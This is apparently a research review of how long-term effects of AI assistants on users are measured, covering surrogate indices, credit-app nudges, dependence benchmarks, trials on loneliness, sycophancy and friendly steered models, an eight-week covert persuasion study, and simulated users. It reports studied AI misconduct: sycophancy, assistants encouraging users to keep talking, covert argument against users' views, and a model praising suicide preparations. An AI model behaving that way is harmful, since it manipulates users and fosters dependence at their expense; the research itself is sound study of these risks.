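Medina (2021), in *Side Effects of Nudging*, studied a personal finance app in Brazil that sent reminders about the next credit card payment to some of the users in a trial, chosen at random, over two billing cycles in 2015. All 26,069 users in the trial had recently paid a late fee on a credit card, according to its registration, *Selective Attention in Consumer Finance* (Medina, 2018).

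The reminders cut late fees on the cards by 14% but raised overdraft fees on the users' bank accounts by 9%. Total fees rose by 5% among users who had gone overdrawn before and fell by 15% among the rest.

A reminder helps someone who forgot to pay, but not someone who doesn't have the money. Suppose the payday borrower has a card bill due two days before her wages arrive. If a reminder prompts her to pay on time, she avoids a $30 late fee but overdraws her account and owes the bank $35. A developer that measured only late fees would count the reminder as a success and would probably send more.

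Looking at users' other accounts can also show that a suspected harm didn't occur. Medina and Pagel (2023), in *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?*, analysed an experiment in which a bank texted customers to encourage them to save. The customers who responded most saved about 5% more. Their credit card debt didn't change, as it might have if they had saved more by putting their groceries on the card.

A change that has a bad side effect can still leave people better off overall. A 2009 US law restricted the marketing of credit cards to students. Brown, Grodzicki and Medina (2023), in *When Nudges Spill Over*, found that students used cards less but their student loan balances rose by 8.4%. They conclude from a model that the students were better off overall. An evaluator who added up the balances without considering what each loan cost would have missed this.

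### Predicting the outcome from several early measures

In *The Surrogate Index*, the economists Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use proxies more formally, by combining several early measures into a single prediction of the long-run outcome. The method needs data from a trial that has run long enough to collect the early measures, and older records of other people that include both those measures and the long-run outcome.

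1. In the old records, estimate how the long-run outcome Y depends on the early measures S and on background facts X, such as age and income. Call the prediction m(S, X). This is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate m(S, X) for everyone in the trial.
3. Compare the average prediction between the two arms of the trial:

estimated long-run effect = average m(S, X) with the treatment − average m(S, X) without it.

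The estimate is correct if three conditions hold.

- **Fair assignment.** The two arms of the trial were alike at the start, apart from background facts that the researchers can adjust for. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy.** The early measures capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once a researcher knows someone's early measures and background, knowing which arm they were in wouldn't improve the prediction.
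- **Comparability.** The same early measures and background predict the same outcome in the trial as in the old records.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, where researchers had followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and built an index from records at three others. With only the first year and a half of data on work, earnings and welfare payments, the index predicted that the programme would raise employment by an average of 6.1 percentage points over the nine years, compared with a true figure of 6.4.

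Extending the early result would have been much less accurate. The programme raised employment by 11.7 points over the first year and a half, but the effect then faded, and the index allowed for that. Similarly, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after the first month, estimates from an index were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue a company actually received over 18 months.

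These results depend heavily on the surrogacy condition. When Athey and colleagues dropped it, the same year and a half of data could only place the programme's effect on employment between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Without the long-run outcomes of the people in the trial, nobody can check whether the condition holds.

### How the card experiment breaks the index

Suppose a bank's old records show that people who automatically pay the minimum owe £2,400 on average, and people with fixed payments owe £2,000. (These figures are invented.) Hiding the minimum option moves 20% of cardholders from one type of payment to the other. An index that used only the type of payment would predict a change in average debt of

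0.20 × (£2,000 − £2,400) = −£80.

Guttman-Kenney and colleagues' figure of 4.5% comes from much the same calculation, but uses the trial's control group instead of old records. It was wrong partly because hiding the option also led some people to miss payments and others to pay less by hand. The type of payment doesn't capture these effects on debt, so surrogacy failed.

The calculation also assumes that fixed payments caused the £400 difference. People who choose a fixed payment unprompted may simply have more money, which hiding an option on a screen wouldn't change. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that an unobserved common cause like this can bias an index even if the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early measures.

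More proxies would probably have helped here. An index that included total payments and spending would have predicted little change in debt, because neither had changed much. Athey and colleagues recommend using several measures for this reason. In their example, clicks on an advertisement predict sales when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. But researchers can only add measures they think of and have records for. Someone with data from a single credit card couldn't have included the overdraft fees in Medina's study.

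More measures don't help if the effect changes direction. UK payday loans briefly reduced missed payments on other debts, so an index based on the first two months of payments could have predicted a lasting improvement. Similarly, when a credit limit rises, the borrower at first uses a smaller share of it but goes on to owe more.

AI assistants make both surrogacy and comparability harder to defend. The payday borrower will keep asking for advice after the early measurements end, and that later advice will also affect her debt. Sigerson and colleagues note that any permanent change to a service violates the standard surrogacy condition in this way. Comparability is doubtful because the old records would come from people who used an earlier model or no assistant at all. Four advances in two months might predict a year of borrowing if the assistant always suggests another advance, but not if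 it starts asking about instalments after the fourth.

### How often do early results mislead?

The workshop's participants were more optimistic about short experiments than the credit studies might suggest, and agreed that an effect seldom changes direction between the short and the long run. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments that Sigerson and colleagues cite, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. It was also hard to find a better proxy for a long-run measure than its own early value. For debt, that would mean predicting debt after a year from debt after two months, rather than from clicks or ratings.

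But two months is short compared with the payday borrower's year. The platforms also mostly track business outcomes, such as the number of daily users, and a user who becomes dependent on an assistant would look like a success on that measure.

The exceptions are also worryingly similar to the problem with assistants. Participants thought reversals were more common when a company changes the quality of what it shows people, or when a game extracts more money from players, who later leave. For example, Facebook removed some of its filters against clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. This group was more active than other users by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

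Nobody knows how rare reversals are. Participants thought published work exaggerates how common they are because reversals make interesting reading. But companies usually stop an experiment early if it is clearly going badly, so their long experiments include few harmful changes. An index that companies check only against those experiments may be least reliable for the changes that hurt people.

A proxy can also stop predicting long-run outcomes once a company tries to improve it. One participant described a service where people who were active on day 7 also tended to be active on day 60. A team could raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that morning, but this would do little to raise activity on day 60. Similarly, if a developer judged its assistant by how often users said they felt "in control of my money", the assistant could learn to encourage that feeling without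 giving them more control.

Early measures are still useful for choosing which versions of an assistant to test for longer, and for stopping a trial that is going badly. They are much weaker evidence that a version is safe. The workshop's participants concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, even though a faster method would benefit them commercially.

### Benchmarks that score the assistant

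Some researchers use a still cheaper proxy, which requires no users. They score assistants for behaviour that seems likely to make people dependent.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a benchmark with 809 criteria, each naming one helpful or harmful behaviour, such as making value judgements on the user's behalf. For each criterion, an AI model plays a user in six conversations with the assistant, and another model judges whether the behaviour occurred.

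The first release covered ten models and 48,540 conversations. The models did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided the harmful behaviours in 16.3% of tests. They often did a student's analysis instead of helping the student do it. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking to them in 1.7% of tests. The simulated users deliberately pressured the models, so these figures don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

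The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, has an emotional-support benchmark called Cognitive Atrophy Bench. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) defines cognitive atrophy as a pattern in which repeated replies shift work such as coping and deciding from the user to the AI. According to Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026), in *When AI helps too much*, the team had five models generate 42,230 replies using 1,576 real counselling conversations. Clinical experts and graduate students in psychology and related programmes then rated the replies on 20 attributes, such as how directive a reply is and whether it asks open questions. In longer conversations, the models gave more directions and asked fewer open questions.

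This benchmark measures atrophy in the assistant's replies, although the word usually describes something that happens to a person. Badawi and Dolatabadi state that they aren't diagnosing users or claiming that one conversation causes harm.

Both teams checked their scores against human judgement. For ImpactBench, experts agreed with the judge model in 80.5% of assessments. This suggests that the model can usually tell whether a behaviour occurred, but it doesn't show how the behaviour affects people. MIT Media Lab calls its criteria "behavioral proxies" and says that linking them to real outcomes over longer periods is an essential next step. Badawi and Dolatabadi don't report any outcomes in users either.

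A surrogate index would need records linking assistants' scores to their users' later dependence. Neither benchmark comes with such records, so nobody can calculate m(S, X) or say how much less dependent users would be if an assistant scored ten points higher. Surrogacy would be doubtful even with the records, because dependence may also come from how often people use the assistant, or from its being available in the middle of the night.

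Some behaviours could even affect long-run outcomes in the opposite direction from the one assumed. Telling the payday borrower to phone her lender and ask for instalments is directive, but it might end her need for advances. An assistant that asks thoughtful open questions might encourage her to reflect, or she might enjoy its company so much that she talks to it every night. The clinicians' view that open questions build independence is plausible, but it comes from experience with human counsellors, whose sessions end after an hour.

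Developers could test whether better scores mean less dependence by randomly giving users versions of an assistant with different scores and following them for long enough to measure dependence. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index purely from experiments takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components, or at least 809 for ImpactBench. Testing every behaviour this way would be impractical, so a developer would have to pick a few or combine them into one score. But even one long trial could show that a version with much better scores left its users just as dependent, as the card experiment did for automatic payments and debt.

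## What have experiments lasting weeks found about AI assistants?

Between May and July 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups are evidence of how two weeks without AI affects people who are used to having it.

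Researchers call this a deactivation experiment, and its baseline is having no AI assistant. The participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly to get things done, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected from them were about relationships or personal reflection. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Even the control group gave up AI for one day, partly so that its members would be less likely to guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

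| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | down 0.10 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after AI use resumed | down 0.16 |
| In-person interactions | up 0.18 |
| Feeling of social support | up 0.10 |
| Emotional state and general well-being | no clear change |
| Time spent working | no clear change |

A fall of 0.10 standard deviations is small, enough to move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The gap between the groups in daily social contact widened over the two weeks, so it would have been smaller in a shorter trial. In written answers at the end, 42% of the people who had given up AI described better social lives, and another 42% described little or no change. About 8% mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from an AI.

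The result is fairly fragile. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, but the effect they found was a third of that size. If giving up AI had no effect on loneliness, chance would produce a result this strong nearly 3% of the time.

Participants also dropped out, at a higher rate in the control group. By the end of the two weeks, 14% of those who gave up AI and 26% of the controls had left. At the follow-up two weeks later, 24% and 34% were missing. If the controls who left were mainly people with busy social lives, those who stayed would be lonelier on average, which would make giving up AI look more beneficial than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the end-of-trial answers to account for the dropouts and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics they had recorded.

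It also isn't clear why the fall in loneliness lasted. The people who had given up AI said they were still using it less two weeks later. But some of them shared their ChatGPT usage data, which showed no significant difference between their usage and the control group's. The fall may have lasted because they kept up the habit of asking people for things.

At the follow-up, but not earlier, people who had given up AI felt more competent and more in control of their own lives, by 0.18 standard deviations each. The trial did not test what people could do, so how capable they felt is its closest measure of loss of skill.

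### Stopping is different from never starting

Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, as one would expect if AI gradually takes the place of human contact. But the trial randomised only who stopped. People had chosen when to sign up, and those who joined early may differ from later users in age, work or temperament.

A deactivation experiment measures what happens when existing users stop using an assistant. For habits that recover quickly, this may be close to the effect of never having had one, but for debt it could be far off. If the payday borrower gave up her assistant for two weeks, the app would still take back the last $45 on payday, and she would still be short. The trial might find no effect even if the assistant's suggestions had caused the whole problem. Similarly, a friendship that has lapsed over a year may not revive in two weeks.

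The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Two weeks without AI is a novelty, and people who agree to it may make an unusual effort to see friends. Those who complied with the two-week break earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. Everyone in the trial had been willing to stop for $40 a week, so the trial probably excluded the people most attached to their assistants.

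Because the trial removed every assistant at once, it also can't show a developer which feature to change.

### Four weeks with a friendlier assistant

Most of the other trials gave everyone an assistant and varied how it behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how much the assistant acted like a friend. They made five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B using a steering vector, a pattern of internal activity that researchers can add to a model to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The coldest version was formal and businesslike, while the warmest joked, shared confidences and expressed feelings.

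Researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to a version of an AI model and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or political issues, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations. The study mainly compared versions that sought a relationship with the user with versions that avoided one.

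| Measure | Relationship-seeking versions, compared with relationship-avoiding ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was (0–100) | 7.4 points higher | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood by the AI (0–100) | 10.3 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with the warmer versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | 6.0 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with the warmer versions |
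| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | 5.8 points higher | Asked only before and after |
| Emotional and social health | No clear difference | Measured only before and after |

People found the friendly assistants less and less appealing, yet grew sadder about leaving them. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can go on wanting something they enjoy less. They found both rising sadness and falling enjoyment in 23% of participants. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern.

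The researchers call this pattern "dependency", which seems too strong. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose a daily companion, and some sadness at a goodbye is normal. Nobody tested whether participants had become less able to manage without the AI. The null result on emotional health is more solid, because the estimate is precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction over the four weeks.

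The clearest sign of a cumulative effect was a growing gap in reliance, which here means wanting to take problems to the AI between sessions and acting on what it says. People who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. They also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations.

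That doesn't necessarily mean that personal conversations harmed them. Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 people talked to the AI once and came back a month later. People who had talked about personal matters for a month had about the same emotional health as this group, while those who had talked about politics had better emotional health. This comparison suggests that a month of personal conversations did no harm but lacked the benefit of political ones. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start.

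In a randomised comparison from the second study, a single conversation with a relationship-seeking version had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later. Four weeks of conversations did have an effect, which a test of one session would have missed.

### Three weeks of being agreed with

Even a pleasant assistant may affect how people see their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a main trial that randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no assistant. Those given an assistant, always a version of GPT-4o, had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The suggested topics involved questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where the assistant's agreement could do some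 harm.

People with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They also became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from friends and family. Both differences were about 0.2 standard deviations. But they spent no less time with other people and felt no less understood by them, and their general mood was no different.

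Only some of these effects grew with time. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and then held steady. The feeling of being understood by the AI increased over the three weeks, and faster with the sycophantic version, even though the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations. Consumer assistants often keep one, so the effect could be stronger outside the trial.

The satisfaction result shows that flattery was worse than neutrality, but not whether either assistant was worse than having none. Ibrahim and colleagues did include a group with no AI, but its members filled in only the first and last surveys, and the questions about satisfaction and advice were in the weekly ones.

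In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three kinds of assistant without knowing which was which, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Are heavy users worse off?

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, and what kind of topics they discussed. In the latest version of the paper, none of these assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, but this is a correlation and not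 an experimental result, because the amount of use was not randomly assigned.

Participants who used the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. But they chose how much to use it, and loneliness may be the reason some used it more.

The correlation doesn't point the same way in every study. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024), people used a companion chatbot for seven days, and those who sent more messages had a larger drop in loneliness. This is weak evidence too, because the analysis was exploratory, the result only just reached significance, and the number of words people wrote made no difference.

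The deactivation trial offers a better check on whether heavier daily use makes people lonelier. The fall in loneliness was unrelated to how much time people said they spent with AI each day. If heavier use had made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have gained the most from stopping. Everyone in that trial used ChatGPT regularly, though, and people are often poor at estimating their own screen time.

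De Freitas and colleagues' title also appears to contradict Zhao and colleagues, since participants were less lonely with AI in the De Freitas trial and less lonely without it in the Zhao trial. Both findings could be right, because a companion chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening, while someone who asks a general assistant for recipes may phone their mother a little less. The two trials also studied different products over different periods.

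### Three in four took the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) examined how often users act on an assistant's advice. In the study, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group chatted about hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group, which had also received suggestions from the chatbot. The share was 78% when the chatbot had access to personal details about the user and 74% when it did not. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious or hard-to-reverse consequences as advice about trivial matters. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have exaggerated to please the researchers.

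The advice did little to improve people's well-being. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, by 0.09 on the researchers' well-being scale. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Between 6% and 8% of participants had crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety, with similar rates in every group.

Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to block harmful replies before anyone saw them. It blocked only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, so the trial is a fair test of advice that would pass a safety review. The trial can show that people act on such advice, but it can't show what happens when they do so 26 times, because each person had only one conversation.

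### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether small influences add up to change many people's minds when an assistant quietly argues for the same view for two months. The study included 3,160 registered voters from three US states.

The team built their own assistant, with web search and other common features, and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned some participants to a version instructed to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation, such as after a question about jobs or personal finances. The other participants used the assistant without this instruction. At the end, some of them, randomly chosen, had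 one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Expressed as votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the effects were about 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign that the covert effect was growing.

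The covert version seldom argued about universal basic income because the subject seldom came up. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least 80 conversations over the eight weeks, ten a week, but an average of only two or three touched on it. After five weeks, two-thirds of the people assigned to this version had not encountered an argument about it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, the subject never came up for 40% of the group during the trial.

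The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the open conversation, because people answered the questions immediately after it. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably. Participants' opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

That fading matters for whether influences accumulate. Suppose a weekly influence moves someone by an amount a, and a share k of any earlier effect survives from one week to the next. After n weeks the total is

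a(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹).

If k is less than 1, the total levels off at a ÷ (1 − k). The fall from 0.17 to 0.10 over three weeks corresponds to a k of about 0.84, so a weekly nudge that faded at that rate would never add up to much more than six times its first effect. If k is 1, nothing fades, and the total keeps growing for as long as the influence continues. (This is only an illustration. It assumes that the tenth nudge works as well as the first.)

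The payday borrower's case differs from the persuasion trial in both respects. She raises the subject herself every payday, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for an opening. Her losses also don't fade. A $3.99 fee from January still leaves her $3.99 poorer in December, so k is 1, or more than 1 if she has to borrow to replace the money.

The trial is good evidence that a repeated influence doesn't always build up into a large one. Li and colleagues also point out that a later reply can correct an earlier mistake. An evaluator therefore needs to know how strong the influence is on one occasion, how often it reaches people, and how much of its effect lasts.

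### Fewer overdraft fees, for some

The trial that came closest to measuring a credit outcome used emails instead of a chatbot. *Using AI and Behavioral Finance to Cope With Limited Attention* (Ben-David, Mintz and Sade, 2020) studied 39,607 users of Mint, a budgeting app that connected to people's bank accounts. A machine-learning system estimated each user's chance of going overdrawn in the coming week and triggered an email warning when the chance was high.

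Over four months in 2018, the researchers randomly assigned users to receive Mint's existing message, one of two simpler messages, or no message. One simpler message was about avoiding a fee and the other was about saving money. The figures below compare each group with the users who got no message.

| Message | Reduction in overdraft fees after one week | Reduction after four months | Average saving over four months |
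|---|---|---|---|
| Mint's existing message | 5.3% | 3.3% | $9.33 |
| Simple, about avoiding a fee | 9.25% | 8.9% | $25.16 |
| Simple, about saving money | 9.44% | 4.9% | $13.85 |

After a week, the two simple messages looked equally effective. After four months, the one about avoiding a fee had worked almost twice as well. A company that chose between them after the first week might have picked the one whose effect later halved.

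Ben-David and colleagues report in the later, peer-reviewed version of their paper that reminders help and that simpler ones help more. Repeated small prompts can evidently do people some good over several months, though only about 31% of the users who were sent a simple message ever opened one.

People outside the bottom quarter by income got most of the benefit. Ben-David and colleagues suggest that poorer users may avoid bad news about their accounts, have too much else to deal with, or have no cheaper way to borrow. The last explanation fits Medina's trial in Brazil, where reminders to pay credit card bills pushed some people into overdraft.

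The outcome was also narrow. A Mint user who avoided a $35 overdraft fee by taking a cash advance would have counted as a success, even if they did this every fortnight.

### Most of these trials would have ended too early

| Study | People | How long the treatment lasted | Last measurement after the start | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | One day without AI |
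| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | Other ways of using the chatbot |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | Relationship-avoiding versions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | A neutral version |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | 20 minutes | 2–3 weeks | A chat about hobbies |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | The same assistant without the instruction |
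| Ben-David and colleagues | 39,607 | 4 months | 4 months | No reminders |

If the study of UK payday borrowers had been as short as any of the chatbot trials in the table, it would have ended while the borrowers still looked better off than the rejected applicants. If it had been as long as the Mint trial, it would have continued for a month or two longer and still missed most of the harm. The Texas researchers followed bankruptcies for two years.

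Other studies of chatbot users leave the same gap, since the longest that Mitchell and colleagues list in their review lasted 12 weeks. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may not behave as they would at home when they have to talk to a chatbot on a schedule and know that researchers are reading the conversations. A quarter of Zhao and colleagues' control group left within weeks, so keeping people on such a schedule for a year would be hard.

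Longer trials wouldn't necessarily find more harm. The friendly assistants lost much of their appeal within a month, the effect of sycophancy on where people turn for advice levelled off early, and the effect of covert persuasion did not grow. The trials that measured general well-being mostly found no effect, and some of their estimates were quite precise. These results are reassuring about moods and opinions, which can recover, but less informative about money, because none of the chatbot trials recorded what participants owed or paid in fees.

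The payday borrower has 26 paydays in a year. A trial as long as the one Zhao and colleagues ran would cover one of them, and a trial as long as the one Velez and colleagues ran would cover four. After four paydays, she would have paid about $27 of the year's $176.

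## Can simulated users show effects that take years?

A computer can simulate forty years of advice from an AI assistant, which is longer than anyone will run a trial. Researchers have simulated long-term use in two ways. A life-cycle simulation puts realistic questions to a real assistant and uses an economic model to work out what would happen to someone who followed the answers. This method has to assume how people respond to advice. A user simulation generates those responses by having one AI model play the person and another play the assistant, so its accuracy depends on how well the first model imitates a person.

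### A lifetime of advice, one year at a time

Choukhmane and colleagues used the life-cycle method. Of the 1,000 adults they surveyed, 952 wrote messages that were specific enough and didn't appear to be AI-generated. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start at age 22 with no savings and retire at 65. Each simulated year has five steps, shown here with the paper's example.

1. Record the person's situation. A 26-year-old earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380 in savings and investments.
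2. Draw a set of messages at random from survey respondents of similar age, income and employment status. In this case the writer was 25, had about $80,000 saved and wanted to go out more. The program replaces the writer's age, income and savings with the simulated person's, and leaves the rest alone.
3. Send the messages to GPT-5.2. It recommends an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun.
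4. Have a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turn the advice into amounts. The person should spend $44,378 this year, put $5,400 into bonds and put $12,445 into diversified stock funds.
5. Draw the year's pay changes, job losses and investment returns at random, in line with US data. This person's pay rises to $73,016 and their wealth to $43,310.

The next year starts from the new figures, with a new set of messages.

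The results were broadly favourable. Nearly all the simulated people came to own diversified stock funds, held a smaller share of their wealth in stocks after about age 45, and built up large savings for retirement. The advice was weaker when they lost their jobs. Their income fell by about half, and the models recommended cutting spending by a similar percentage, although they had savings to draw on. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

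The researchers then repeated the simulation with messages from one group of respondents at a time. They kept the same job losses and investment returns, so any difference had to come from the messages and the replies.

| Messages written by | Average wealth at 60, relative to everyone else's messages | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got any of five financial questions wrong | 4.1% lower | Less in stocks |
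| People who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice | 5.7% lower | Less saved |
| Women | 4.1% lower | Less in stocks |

These gaps came from small differences in each year's advice. Women's messages led to an average share in stocks about 3 percentage points lower than men's. In a separate test, the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender. The female label alone lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by about half a point in that year. No reviewer would fail a reply for that. (Holding less in stocks also reduces risk, so the lower wealth isn't necessarily a harm.)

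### What the life-cycle method leaves out

The simulated people always follow the assistant's recommendations, but real users may not. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may recommend saving so much because people tend to fall short of their targets. If so, real users would end up with less than the simulated ones.

The assistant does not remember what it recommended the year before. The messages also come from a newly drawn respondent each year, so following the advice can change a person's finances but not their habits, their confidence or how often they ask for help. The simulation therefore cannot show a user becoming dependent on the assistant.

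The gap is wider for debt because nobody in the economic model can borrow, so the payday borrower couldn't take even her first $45 advance.

### What $40 a month does to a card balance

Adding debt to this kind of simulation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose someone owes $3,000 on a credit card at 24% a year, or 2% a month, and stops using the card. One version of an assistant suggests paying $80 a month and another suggests $120. If B(t) is the balance after t months and P is the payment, then

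B(t+1) = 1.02 × B(t) − P.

The number of months needed to clear the debt is

n = −ln(1 − 0.02 × 3,000 ÷ P) ÷ ln(1.02).

| Monthly payment | Time to repay | Total interest |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 70 months | $2,600 |
| $120 | 35 months | $1,200 |

Paying $120 a month instead of $80 halves the time needed to clear the debt and saves $1,400. The first month's interest is $60, so an $80 payment reduces the debt by only $20, while a $120 payment reduces it by $60. Someone reviewing either reply alone would probably approve it, since both payments eventually clear the debt.

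The arithmetic is reliable, but the outcome also depends on what the user does. If she is told to pay $120 and manages $100, she needs 47 months and pays about $1,630 in interest. If paying $120 leaves her short and she puts $40 of groceries on the card every month, the debt falls no faster than it would have with the $80 payment. In a study by Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, UK cardholders similarly offset larger automatic payments by paying less manually. A life-cycle simulation would miss such offsetting unless someone had programmed it in.

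Random variation in the advice is a smaller problem. When Choukhmane and colleagues ran the same messages through their process five times, the recommended spending for the year had a median standard deviation of about $3,200. The two card payments differ by $480 a year, so an evaluator who asked each version once could easily get the comparison backwards. Averaging over a thousand queries to each version should reveal the difference.

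### A model that plays the user

In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI models play users aged 3 to 29. Their framework, Theater-Stage-Judge, simulates 30 days of conversation with a companion chatbot, with up to seven exchanges a day. They tested six companion models in 432 trials.

Each simulated user has a set of psychological variables, such as separation anxiety, scored from 0 to 1. The "Theater" part of the program writes three possible scenes for the day and picks one, partly according to the user's state and partly at random. In the "Stage" part, one model turns the user's scores into an inner monologue, and another uses the monologue to talk to the companion in character. At the end of the day, a "director" model reads the conversation and adjusts each variable by at most 0.2:

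s(t+1) = s(t) + Δs, with the result kept between 0 and 1.

The "Judge", GPT-4.1, scores the companion's replies for each day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). If a day scores 0 or 1, the judge checks earlier days for replies that may have led to the problem and takes a point off those days' scores. This is meant to catch replies that look harmless when the companion gives them, but hindsight could lead the judge to penalize replies that were reasonable at the time.

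Companions scored worst with users aged 19 to 29, at 2.64 on average. With this group, they scored particularly low on encouraging independence (1.92) and reconnecting users with other people (2.06). They did better at following explicit rules, such as protecting sensitive data.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that short tests overestimate safety. Their main evidence is the share of trials in which the average score so far is at least as high as the day 1 score. By day 30 this share had fallen to between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the companion model, with an average of 47% across the six models. But the share has to start at 100%, because on day 1 the average is the day 1 score. It would then fall to about half even if a companion's scores varied randomly around a constant level, because the day 1 score would be above the long-run average about half the time. So this measure is weak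 evidence that companions become less safe over time. Comparing the average scores in the first and last weeks would be a fairer test.

They also estimate that a simulation needs about 20 days, or 140 exchanges, to give a stable picture of the risk. We can't use that estimate to decide how long to follow real people. A simulated child's separation anxiety can change by up to 0.2 a day, so it can go from none to the maximum in five days. If real children change more slowly, 20 simulated days might correspond to several months.

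The larger problem is that the director model determines how each conversation affects the user. If it treats flattery as a cause of dependence, simulated users who are flattered will become dependent, whether or not real users do.

### Messages written in advance

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht et al., 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which people came to serious harm after using chatbots. GPT-5 expanded these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes. It then wrote the users' messages, which grew more alarming in stages based on clinical models of conditions such as addiction and psychosis. The researchers sent the messages to four AI models, producing 157,054 exchanges. GPT-5 Mini judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely.

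The judge rated 53% of replies as improving the situation and 37% as worsening it, excluding the opening messages, which contained no sign of a crisis. GPT-5 improved the situation 87% of the time on average, compared with 26% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play. Even GPT-5 did worse with early signs of trouble, improving the situation in 76% of replies at the first stage and 93% at the fourth. When a user in one scenario about suicide had set up automatic bill payments and written down passwords for a niece, Google's Gemma 3 praised this as practical.

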